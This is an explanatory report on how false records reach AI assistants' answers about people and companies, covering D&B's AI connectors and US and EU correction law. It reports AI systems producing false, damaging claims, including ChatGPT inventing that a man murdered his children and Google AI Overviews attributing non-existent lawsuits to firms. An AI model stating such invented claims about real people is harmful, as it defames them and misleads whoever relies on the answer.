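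Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) released an assistant called ChatD&B in October 2024. The company's *D&B AI System Card for ChatD&B for Data Blocks* (2025) lists 14 tools that the assistant can use, including ones that match a company's name and address to a D-U-N-S number, fetch its payment history and PAYDEX score, and fetch its risk scores. D&B did not train the underlying models on its own data, so ChatD&B's facts about a firm should come from these lookups.

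News articles and web pages don't come with a D-U-N-S number. To search them, software often converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Texts with close embeddings are about similar things, but they may be about different companies. A question about lawsuits against Northgate Builders could bring back an article about a lawsuit against another builder in the same town.

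The table shows five places where the answer about Northgate could go wrong.

| Where the error arises | Example | Would correcting the provider's file fix the next answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The record | A supplier reports a paid invoice as unpaid | Yes, if the software fetches the record again |
| The match | The software picks Northgate Building Supplies | No, since both firms' files may already be right |
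| The copy | The program reads a report that it saved last month | Only after the program fetches a new one |
| The summary | The record shows one late payment in 2023, which Northgate disputes, and the model writes "pays late" | No |
| The answer | The model adds a lawsuit that appears nowhere in the record | No |

The lost date and dispute flag are easy to overlook because a reader who checks the record will find a late payment. Old data can be just as hard to spot. When D&B's payment updates failed in 2022, an assistant that looked up an affected score would have received a number that looked current, with no sign that recent payments were missing.

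### When several agents look up the same firm

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. D&B's chief data officer, Gary Kotovets, told VentureBeat that the company had to rebuild its database for agents. Human analysts could work out which company an ambiguous name referred to, but an agent needs an answer in less than a second. D&B therefore added software that tries to match the name in every query to one specific company.

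The risk grows when a customer chains several agents together. One might check a firm's credit, another its identity and a third its risk as a supplier, each with its own query to D&B. If each query finds the right firm 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all three find it 0.99³, or about 97%, of the time. In the other 3% of cases, at least one agent works from another firm's record, and the final report may combine the two firms' data without any sign of it, creating a mixed file that exists only in that report.

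D&B offers a verification agent that checks whether the other agents are still working on the same company. It should catch an agent that switches to a different company, but it would not catch a false late payment in the right company's file. The FTC's complaint against D&B also alleged that some companies had duplicate files. The verification agent may not help much with those either, because all three agents could use the same D-U-N-S number even if its file holds only part of the firm's history.

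### Dun & Bradstreet's data in Claude and ChatGPT

Dun & Bradstreet has moved quickly from its own chatbot to other companies' assistants. In October 2025, it launched D&B.AI, a set of products that uses D-U-N-S numbers to tie language models' answers to particular firms (Dun & Bradstreet, 2025). In May 2026, it announced that it would bring its risk data into Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for checks on new business customers (Dun & Bradstreet, 2026). In June, it announced the same for OpenAI's ChatGPT and coding agent, Codex, for financial work that includes credit applications. The connections use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link a model to outside data and tools.

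According to Dun & Bradstreet's *AI Connectors*, customers can use the firm's data to evaluate credit applications and set credit limits in ChatGPT, or to screen a company and document the decision in Claude. Other AI systems can consult the data before they approve a supplier. The June announcement also promotes "automated business credit decisions", which combine D&B's data with a rules-based engine. If fixed rules make the decision, the same record should produce the same result each time, which a language model cannot guarantee. But a false record would then produce the same wrong refusal each time, perhaps without anyone reading the record.

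D&B calls the data "verified" and says that its connectors reduce hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model. This is plausible, since a model is less likely to make up facts about a firm when the firm's real record is in its prompt. D&B also says it runs about 100 billion checks a month. That averages about 156 checks a month for each of the 642 million businesses in its database, and each record has up to 11,000 fields. The number of checks also doesn't measure how often the data is wrong. For example, software can confirm that a payment date has the right format without checking whether the payment was late.

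Dun & Bradstreet promises less in its contract than in its marketing. Its *General Terms & Conditions* (2024) provide the company's services "as is" and disclaim any warranty that they are accurate, complete or current. Customers who use its scores to decide on credit or insurance must promise not to rely on the scores alone. An automated decision can still meet that condition, for example by also using the customer's own sales records. The terms also prohibit customers from putting the company's data into generative AI, such as ChatGPT, without approval. The new connectors presumably count as an approved route.

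D&B warns in ChatD&B's system card that the assistant may give incomplete or inaccurate answers and is not intended for automated decisions about companies. D&B evaluated the assistant's fairness to those companies only in how it handles data on the diversity of their owners. These limits may not apply to the connectors that D&B launched later, which it sells partly for making decisions.

### How readily does a model accept a false record?

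In *ClashEval*, an early test of this question, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six language models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and locations, each with a relevant passage. In some versions of the passage, the researchers had changed the answer slightly or absurdly. The models replaced a correct answer of their own with a false one from the passage more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had given their original answer a low probability.

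Newer models have replaced all of those in the test, so 60% is not a measured rate for today's assistants. The questions also did not involve credit reports or company checks. The two patterns are more useful than the percentage, because a false payment record combines both of the conditions that led the models to accept wrong data. It is usually plausible, and the model has little or no knowledge to check it against. A model might well flag a record as doubtful if it showed a world-famous company as bankrupt, but its training probably included nothing to contradict a record that Northgate Builders paid an invoice 40 days late.

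Better reasoning alone can't solve this, so the model needs evidence from another source, such as the builder's bank statement. It could also consult a second database, but that database may have copied the first. LexisNexis' *Nexis Solutions Integrates Dun & Bradstreet's Comprehensive AI-Ready Business Data* (August 2025) announced that the company was adding D&B's data to a service it offers for generative AI. An agent that checked a D&B record against that service might only be comparing it with a copy of the same record.

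D&B tested whether its assistant, ChatD&B, produced the output that testers expected. The assistant passed 99% of more than 150 scenarios, so it failed one or two. With so few tests, it would be hard to rule out a true failure rate of nearly 5%, even if the scenarios were typical of customers' questions. ChatD&B could also pass a test and still mislead a customer if it accurately repeated a false late payment from a record.

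### The complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints over false statements that ChatGPT made about people. Both concern answers that the model produced without a reliable source, a problem that retrieval can reduce.

The first complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to the complaint, Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI said this was impossible. The company could block his data on certain prompts, but the false date would remain in the system. OpenAI also did not disclose where the date came from, according to the complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had learned from a page with the wrong date or had guessed.

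noyb filed the complaint in Austria. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Irish data protection regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in October 2026, two and a half years after it was filed.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. These true details made the story look as if it came from a real record.

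In Holmen's case, the error came from the model. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that a hallucination is new content rather than a copy of something false in the training data. That seems right here, since noyb mentions no article or record that contained the story. It also means Holmen has no source to correct.

Retrieval did help him. OpenAI later made ChatGPT search the web when someone asks who a person is, and it stopped producing the murder story. noyb warns that the false information may still be in the model, and that nobody outside OpenAI can check. If it is, ChatGPT could repeat it when it answers without searching. The improvement also depends on what the search finds. Someone who shares a name with a convicted murderer might be worse off with retrieval than without it.

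noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. It filed the complaint in Norway in March 2025, and the Irish regulator now leads the case. In late November 2026, noyb listed the case as pending, with no new entry since June 2025.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because Google search results described a lawsuit that never existed. On 2 September 2024, its executives searched for the company on Google and found an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and places above the search results. According to PPC Land, the summary contained a false claim that the Minnesota attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. It also contained claims that Wolf River had misled customers about savings and tricked homeowners into contracts with hidden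 fees.

The summary cited sources, including newspaper coverage and the attorney general's April 2022 press release about a lawsuit against other solar companies and lenders. Wolf River alleges in its complaint that none of the sources contained the claims Google attributed to them. If that is right, the sources were accurate and Google's system attributed other companies' legal troubles to Wolf River. One possible explanation is that a search for Wolf River and lawsuits returned pages about solar companies in Minnesota, and the model inserted Wolf River's name. The details also changed with the wording of the search, with one version dating the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024.

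Wolf River tried and failed to fix the problem with Google's own tools, according to Deccan Herald. It then sued in March 2025. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it" once it learned of the problem. But on 11 November 2025, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced a statement that the company was facing a lawsuit from the attorney general.

The complaint has unusually specific evidence of harm. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the statements were false. A non-profit organisation ended projects worth $174,000. The company cited about $388,000 in cancelled contracts in total and said it had customers' names and letters showing why they cancelled. It also claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later put its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Those estimates would need much more support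 than the cancelled contracts do, since sales can fall for many reasons.

No court has yet decided whether Google is liable. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to have evidence of lost business and does not appear to be a public figure. By contrast, a Georgia court in 2025 rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it.

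### Sources that don't support the answer

Other plaintiffs describe similar mistakes. James Keene, an author who calls himself a former FBI operative, alleges that a Google AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although the article did not include that claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he also alleges that Google kept publishing false claims about him until at least late September 2026, long after he had told the company they were wrong. A judge let part of his case proceed that month, but he has not yet proved his allegations.

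Two Munich publishers sued Google after an AI Overview wrongly linked them to fraudulent schemes. They had sent Google a formal demand to stop, but it did not correct the summary (ASIS, 2026). A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

In Wolf River's and Keene's accounts, anyone who opened the cited pages could have found the mistake. Someone who checked an answer based on a false D&B record would find the same mistake in the record. Errors that come from the record are therefore less likely to end in a lawsuit, even if they are more common. They are also harder for the affected firm to discover. Wolf River could see the false statement by typing its name into Google, but Northgate Builders cannot see what a timber yard's assistant wrote about it in a private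 chat.

### What a corrected record leaves behind

Suppose Northgate disputes the false late payment and the provider deletes it. If the timber yard's assistant fetches the record again the next day, its answer should improve without anyone retraining the model, as long as the assistant reads the corrected file and not an old copy.

Copies can be several steps from the original. If a reseller refreshes its data every 30 days, a correction takes 15 days on average to reach the reseller. If a lender's system then refreshes from the reseller every 30 days, the correction takes about 30 days on average to reach the lender, and at most about 60. During that time, the provider can truthfully tell Northgate that it has corrected its own file, while the lender's assistant still reports the late payment.

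D&B's terms require customers to delete old information when they receive a newer version, though they may keep archived copies that they don't use for business. But ChatD&B keeps a user's chat history until the user deletes it, so an employee who reopens last month's chat will see last month's answer. If the employee asks another question there, the assistant may base its answer partly on the old text.

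A summary can outlast the record it was based on. The timber yard's assistant might save a note in the yard's customer database that Northgate is a "slow payer". A year later, another agent could retrieve both the note and the provider's corrected record, which shows prompt payment. Unless the note includes its source and date, the agent cannot tell that it came from a payment record the provider has since deleted. The agent may assume the note reflects the yard's own experience and give it more weight than the correction.

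False answers can also become sources for later ones when people repeat them online. Wolf River found Reddit posts that repeated Google's claims, including one that called the company a "possible devil corp". A model that retrieved those posts and summarised them accurately would still repeat the original mistake. Some of Google's summaries also advised people to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says that several customers did.

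## Which rights of correction exist, and where do they stop?

In the United States and the European Union, people can demand the correction of a false entry about them and get some explanation of why a lender refused them. These rights cover a person's own data, but they apply only partly to scores, barely to models trained on the data, and mostly not to data about companies. Five US federal appeals courts also require a person who sues a furnisher over a failed dispute to show a mistake that the furnisher could have verified objectively and readily.

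The table compares four sets of rules on five points. Those in Colorado and California start on 1 January 2027.

| | US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Colorado's AI law | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the rights | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals who are refused or get much worse terms | Residents dealing with larger businesses |
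| What counts as wrong | False or misleading entries, often only if readily verifiable | Data that are inaccurate or incomplete for their purpose | Factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data, but not scores | Data that are inaccurate for their purpose |
| Who must prove it | The person who sues | The person gives reasonable evidence, and the organisation must show that it complies | The Act sets no standard of proof | The business weighs the circumstances and may ask for documents |
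| Does the person learn that the data mattered? | Yes after a refusal, less reliably after a higher price | On request, with an explanation of how the data counted | Yes, within 30 days | A notice before use, and an explanation on request |
| What a breach costs | Actual damages, or $100 to $1,000 and punitive damages if wilful | Compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to fix it | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

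### Notices after a refusal

Many people first learn of an error from the notice that follows a refusal. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender, landlord, insurer or employer that turns someone down even partly because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The notice must also say that the bureau did not make the decision, and explain how to request a free copy of the report within 60 days and how to dispute mistakes. If a credit score influenced the decision, the notice must include the score and the main factors that lowered it. An employer must send the applicant the report before acting on it, so the applicant can object while the job may still be open.

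A second law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving the application. But lenders don't have to identify the credit-report entry behind those reasons. The mortgage applicant with someone else's $240,000 student loan in her file might be told only that her debts were too high for her income. She would have to go through the report herself to find the loan.

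People charged more for credit may learn less. If a lender uses a report to give some customers materially worse terms than others, it must generally tell them so. But it can instead send every applicant their score and a comparison with other people's scores, which doesn't tell anyone whether they paid more.

The FCRA requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so a false entry doesn't by itself break the law. Someone who sues a bureau under that provision must prove that the report was wrong, that the bureau's procedures were unreasonable, and that the failure caused them harm. The bureau's own records may be the best evidence. In a 2024 case against Equifax, Judge Hamilton noted that the company had kept no record of what it sent to a firm called CreditLink, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). He found it hard to see how, without that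 record, the lower court could have concluded that everything Equifax reported was true.

Some duties give individuals no right to sue. Most courts hold that only regulators can enforce the duty to send refusal notices. Only government bodies can enforce a furnisher's general duty to report accurately. A person can sue a furnisher for investigating a dispute badly, but only if the dispute reached the furnisher through a bureau. Someone who complains only to their lender therefore cannot sue it for a bad investigation.

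### *Roberts v. Carter-Young*

American courts disagree about which mistakes make a report "inaccurate". Some used to ask whether a dispute was about facts or law. Under that approach, a lender had to check whether it had recorded a payment correctly, but not whether a contract obliged the customer to pay.

The collection agency Carter-Young reported to the credit bureaus that Shelby Roberts owed money for repairs to her rented home. Roberts disputed the debt. She said the landlord had never made the repairs or replaced the stove it charged her for, and had billed her in retaliation for an unrelated dispute, according to Woods Rogers' *Fourth Circuit Rules on Furnisher's Duty To Investigate Disputed Debt*. The trial court dismissed her lawsuit because it considered the dispute a legal one. In its appeal brief, Carter-Young (2024) argued that a duty to investigate every dispute would make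 the words "accuracy" and "completeness" in the FCRA meaningless.

In March 2025, the Fourth Circuit (2025) revived the case. It ruled that a legal dispute can count if the furnisher can objectively and readily verify the mistake. A delivery record or a photograph might show whether the landlord replaced the stove. But the court ruled that claims of fraud and retaliation, which depend on the landlord's motive, do not meet the test. It left the trial court to decide whether Roberts's allegations were good enough.

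Consumers who raise legal arguments can still lose under the new *Roberts* test. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Virginia Federal District Court Confirms FCRA Doesn't Reach Legal Disputes* (2026) describes a later case in the same circuit, in which a borrower contested whether a loan was enforceable. The court applied the test and decided that the FCRA did not cover the dispute.

### *Ward v. National Credit Systems*

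Robbin Ward lived in Colorado when his daughter rented a home in Texas in his name. She sent the landlord copies of his driving licence and Social Security card, her own pay stubs altered to show his name, and a forged letter about his income. She fell behind on the rent, the landlord evicted her, and the collection agency National Credit Systems reported the debt as Ward's. He says he found out when he tried to refinance his mortgage.

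Ward sent the agency an identity-theft report and documents showing that he lived and worked in Colorado. The agency saw that his licence matched the one on the application and that his daughter worked for the employer named there, and it kept reporting the debt. Ward said at the time that an unknown thief had stolen both his and his daughter's details, and says he learned only later that she was responsible. A jury found that the agency had negligently failed to investigate, and awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress.

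On 20 July 2026, the Tenth Circuit reversed the verdict in *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc*. The judges reasoned that a person must prove the report was wrong, because the FCRA doesn't require a furnisher to change a correct entry, so investigating a correct entry poorly causes no harm that the person can sue over. They adopted the *Roberts* test for what counts as wrong. If the underlying facts are undisputed, a judge must apply that test before a jury considers how well the furnisher investigated.

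Ward failed the test because the documents didn't rule out that he had let his daughter use his name, or that he had discovered the fraud and protected her. To accept his account, the agency would have had to decide whether he was telling the truth. The court distinguished a Florida case, *Paulino v. Western Funding*, in which a disputed car loan carried the wrong address and Social Security number, so a simple comparison of records pointed to a mistake.

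### Should an error have to be easy to verify?

A debt collector cannot compel witnesses to testify under oath or strangers to hand over documents. If a person's word were enough to remove a debt, a father and daughter could agree that she would rent in his name, stop paying and let him report identity theft. The Tenth Circuit also cited the FCRA's wording, under which a furnisher has reasonable cause to doubt an entry only if it knows something beyond the consumer's allegations. Even some lawyers for consumers see an advantage in dropping the older distinction between legal and factual disputes. Consumer Attorneys' *FCRA Investigations and the Fourth Circuit* (2025) welcomed the change but argued that the new test should not weaken the duty to investigate.

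However, the test protects identity theft victims least when the thief is most competent. A thief who invents a Social Security number leaves a mismatch that the furnisher can find. Ward's daughter had his real documents, so the most important details matched. There is still a true answer to whether Ward agreed to the lease. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Post-Trial Motions*, the trial judge made this point when she upheld the verdict, writing that the jury had implicitly decided the question in his favour.

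The ruling also fits poorly with another part of the FCRA, which requires a furnisher to change, delete or block an entry that it cannot verify after an investigation. If nobody at the agency could tell whether Ward had agreed to the lease, it seems the entry should have been deleted. The court replied that this duty applies when the furnisher itself decides that further checking would be futile, whereas National Credit Systems had decided that the debt was Ward's. This gives furnishers an unfortunate incentive to claim certainty, because a collector that admits it is unsure has to remove the debt, while one that declares the debt correct on the same evidence can keep reporting it.

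Better evidence did exist. The rental application came from an internet address at the daughter's workplace, and she had posted videos showing that she lived at the property. The court said that any failure to find such evidence concerned the quality of the investigation, which it did not decide. In its view, even a confession from the daughter would not have been enough, because the agency would have had to judge whether she was telling the truth about her father.

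Suppose 100 people report identity theft in cases where the documents match, and 80 of them are victims while 20 are trying to escape real debts. Under the Tenth Circuit's test, furnishers could safely keep all 100 debts on file, which would wrong 80 people. Automatic deletion would erase 20 real debts. Which rule is better depends partly on the actual numbers, but a furnisher could avoid some mistakes of both kinds if it had to look for evidence, such as the internet address, before deciding.

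The court suggested that people in Ward's position could also ask the police or a regulator to gather more evidence, or bring another lawsuit for a declaration that they do not owe the debt. Such a declaration may not lead to compensation. Orrick's *Court finds no actionable harm in FCRA case over disputed collection tradeline* (2026) describes a woman in Indiana who had obtained one about a $5,318 debt for an apartment she said she had never occupied. A federal court still ruled for the bureau that had reported the debt.

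Fewer of these cases are now likely to reach a jury. McGuireWoods' *Tenth Circuit Joins Growing Consensus* advises furnishers to seek an early ruling whenever an identity-theft claim depends on believing the consumer over documents. Ward's lawyer, Matt Osborne, discussed the consequences with the local television station Denver7, whose story *Your credit report may be harder to fix* reported that the ruling could make false debts harder to fight.

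### *Sykes v. Experian*

Bureaus have a narrower duty than furnishers in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Cassandra Sykes defaulted on a mortgage and gave her home to the lender in 2016. The deed stated that, in exchange, the lender released her from personal liability and forgave payment. Two years later she went through bankruptcy. In 2022, her Experian report still showed a mortgage balance of $145,952 and a payment of $67,209 due in 2055.

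In *Sykes v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.*, decided on 30 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled against Sykes, who argued that Experian misled lenders by showing both her completed bankruptcy and an outstanding mortgage. The judges said the two entries conflicted only if the bankruptcy had covered the mortgage. The bankruptcy order did not mention the mortgage and included a warning that its exact effect might require legal advice. The court said bureaus must report facts they can find in available records but need not work out the legal effect of documents. It acknowledged that bureaus may therefore report some inaccurate information without being liable for it.

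The same court had ruled against Experian on part of a similar case in 2023. Justia's *Chaitoff v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2023) describes a borrower whose lender had agreed to lower payments for a time, but whose credit report showed only that he was delinquent. Leaving out the agreement could break the law, because its existence was a fact that Experian could report without interpreting anything.

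The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, took a broader view of furnishers' duties in *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022). An Arizona statute had abolished a homeowner's liability after a foreclosure, and the court held that a report showing the debt as still owed was inaccurate. The case differs from *Sykes* partly because Gross sued the lender, which had the loan documents and lawyers to read them. A person with a debt like Sykes's may therefore do better to dispute it through the bureau and, if that fails, sue the furnisher, though how well that works depends on where they live.

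### Federal withdrawals and the dispute over state laws

The FCRA's rules on accuracy and disputes did not change in 2025, but the federal government withdrew much of its guidance on applying the law. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*, by the lawyers Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026), describes how the CFPB cancelled nearly all its FCRA guidance that May. One exception was its advice on plainly impossible data in credit files.

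The cancelled guidance included a 2024 circular on software that scores workers. In it, the CFPB said these scores generally count as consumer reports when an outside company assembles information about people and an employer uses the result to hire or promote. Under that reading, the FCRA gives a rejected applicant the right to receive notice and to dispute the information. A court can still read the statute that way, but the applicant can no longer cite the regulator's view.

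The CFPB also dropped a proposal to bring more data brokers under the FCRA. It would have treated information such as a person's income or credit history as a consumer report, whatever the buyer wanted it for. In December 2024, the CFPB asked for comments on a separate plan to treat debts that people were forced into by their partners as identity theft, so that victims could have them blocked. Kuehn and colleagues found no sign of whether that plan would go ahead.

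Another rule would have removed most medical debts from credit reports. A federal court in Texas struck it down in July 2025, after the CFPB's new leadership stopped defending it and joined the trade associations that had sued. The judge added that state laws banning properly coded medical debts from reports would also conflict with the FCRA. That remark was not needed to decide the case, so it doesn't bind other courts.

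The CFPB took a similarly broad view of federal power in an October 2025 interpretive rule, replacing its 2022 position that states had considerable room to act. The First Circuit had rejected the bureaus' broad reading in 2022, in a case about Maine's laws on medical debt and economic abuse. A state that tried to improve accuracy by requiring bureaus to match all nine digits of a Social Security number, as the National Consumer Law Center has proposed, could expect a challenge on the same grounds.

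### Colorado's law on automated decisions

States have also begun to regulate automated decisions themselves. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new version drops the duties to assess and manage the risk of discrimination but keeps and strengthens some rights for people who receive an unfavorable decision.

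The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about loans, housing, jobs, insurance, education, health care and public benefits in which software is more than a trivial factor. After a refusal, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. If the person asks for more, the organisation must generally name the software and its developer, and say what kinds of personal data the software used and where the data came from. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and have someone reconsider the decision.

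The reviewer must have the power to overturn the result, must look at the relevant primary evidence and must not simply defer to the software. Such a review could have helped Rebecca Sheppard, the Colorado accountant whose letter from the loan's account manager did not persuade the bureaus. A lender that refused her after January 2027 would have to let a trained person consider the letter, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the review would not change her credit file.

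The right to correct the data may also be weaker for credit than it appears. It follows the procedures of Colorado's privacy law, which exempts credit reporting that the FCRA covers. The new Act lifts some of the privacy law's exemptions but apparently not that one, so a person with a false tradeline would probably still have to dispute it with the bureau.

Several other limits matter for the errors described so far:

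- A worse price counts only if it is likely to seriously limit or delay access to the loan or service. An extra $66 a month on a mortgage might not qualify, although errors probably raise prices more often than they cause refusals.
- Software for checking sanctions lists is outside the law, so it would not have covered the false alert that cost Sergio Ramirez a car.
- A tool that only summarises information for a person to review is also outside it. If a landlord's assistant shortened a disputed late payment to "pays late", the applicant might have no rights under this law.
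- Most insurers count as complying if they follow the state's separate insurance rules.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. A company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, though that protection ends in 2030. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and assumed the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time.

Enforcement could begin later than January. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the state agreed to a court order that also covers the law that replaced it. The order bars enforcement over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes a federal task force, set up to identify and contest state AI laws, that could bring further challenges.

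The detailed rules were also unfinished in late October. The Colorado attorney general's office filed a first draft in August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and published a revised one on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a delay of at least a year. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Companies dislike that promise because it isn't binding, but it also suggests that the wrongful refusal of one person would be a low priority.

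### California's narrower reach

California's rules apply to software that fully or largely replaces human judgment in important decisions. Covered businesses must tell people beforehand that they use it and explain the result on request. They must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), published on 20 November, still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both California and Colorado, but called the thresholds "vastly different". California's rules depend on a privacy law that covers only businesses above a certain size or with a certain volume of personal data. That law also exempts much of the data that the FCRA and federal financial-privacy law already regulate, so the new rules may add little for an ordinary refusal based on a credit report.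 According to Mondaq, Colorado's Act covers some data sets that California leaves out.

### Europe: *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. An organisation normally has a month to respond, and while it checks, the person can ask it to stop using the disputed data for most purposes. American law gives no general right to such a pause, so a lender may refuse someone over a disputed debt while the bureau is still investigating.

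The person must still support their claim. In *Deldits* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice said that an authority may ask for whatever evidence it can reasonably expect the person to have. Ward's case might be decided differently under EU law, where data can count as "inaccurate" even if the error is hard to verify, but the court would still have to decide whether to believe him.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In most cases the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result.

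In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice rejected an argument available to credit bureaus for years, that these rules did not apply to them because lenders made the decisions. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the bureau outlined its method but treated the weights as a trade secret.

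The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise have nobody to turn to, because the bureau would say that it did not decide and the lender would not know how the score worked. But if a lender gives real weight to other evidence, the score may no longer determine the outcome, and the bureau can argue that the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

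In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. The court said that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their personal data to reach the result. A formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

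One acceptable explanation might be how the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. That would help people find errors far more than a list of general reasons would. If a lender told the mortgage applicant that her score was 615 but would have been 700 without a $240,000 student loan, she would see the mistake at once.

### The AI Act and errors in training data

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Their providers will have to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and complete as possible. That would cover a fault like the one at the store-card lender, where false defaults made good customers look risky. Providers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million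 or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will not let a borrower demand that a lender remove a particular record from its training data. Regulators will have to find errors in that data, which is hard when the test data contain the same mistakes.

### Models, scores and companies

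No American law described here gives a person the right to correct a trained model. The FCRA covers what a bureau reports about a person, and Colorado only requires developers to describe the categories of training data to the organisations that use their software. The Federal Trade Commission has made some companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, but an individual cannot demand that.

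European law leaves more room for argument. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that a model may contain personal data if someone could extract them from it. Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. That could matter for a language model that has memorised a false statement about someone, the issue in the complaints against OpenAI. It would seldom matter for a simple scoring formula, because a weight for late payments, learned from millions of files, doesn't contain any one borrower's record.

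Scores fall between a person's data and a model. In the US, people can see their scores and dispute the entries behind them, and correcting a file should produce a new score. But a person whose file is correct cannot dispute a score merely because it underestimates them, and Colorado's law expressly excludes scores and predictions from its right of correction. In the EU, a score about an identifiable person is personal data, but a predicted 10% risk of default is not false just because the borrower repays. The right to contest an automated decision is therefore likely to help more than the right to correct data.

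Companies have the least protection. The FCRA, the GDPR and the state laws give correction rights only to individuals, so Northgate Builders could not use any of them to correct its payment record. A sole trader or a named director may be able to correct data about themselves. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business applicants, so an American firm that is refused a loan can get the lender's reasons, though larger firms have to ask in writing. Northgate could then learn that it was refused because of a poor payment history, but it would still have no statutory right to correct that history.

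## How could a correction reach every copy and every decision?

Deleting a false entry from a bureau's file doesn't by itself change the copies that other companies bought, the scores they stored, the models they trained or their past decisions to refuse applications. Tools such as data standards, duties to notify past recipients and fast rescoring for mortgages address parts of this problem, but few oblige a lender to reconsider a decision.

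### After the bureau deletes the loan

Suppose the bureau's software added a stranger's $240,000 student loan to the mortgage applicant's file in February because the two people have the same surname and Social Security numbers that differ by one digit. She disputes the loan on 5 May, and the bureau deletes it on 1 June. Her next score from that bureau should return to about 700.

The loan could still reappear in her file. Somebody does owe the $240,000, so the loan company's ledger is right, and the company will send the same record again next month. The bureau has to note that the loan isn't hers and keep it out of her file, even if another company takes it over and gives it a new account number.

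The other two bureaus may have made the same bad match. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the nationwide bureaus to run an automated system that lets a furnisher report an error it finds to all of them. But a furnisher whose records are right may see nothing to report, so she would probably have to dispute the loan with each bureau.

Other copies are further away:

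- Her mortgage lender has a merged report from 10 March, which it bought through a reseller, and a stored score of 615. A reseller must correct mistakes that it caused, but otherwise it only has to pass a dispute on to the bureau.
- A card issuer saw the loan in April and cut her credit limit.
- A score developer took an anonymised snapshot of the bureau's files in April to train a new model. Her row alone would hardly affect the model, but thousands of bad matches made by the same rule might. The developer would then need to correct the data and retrain, since unlearning only removes records.
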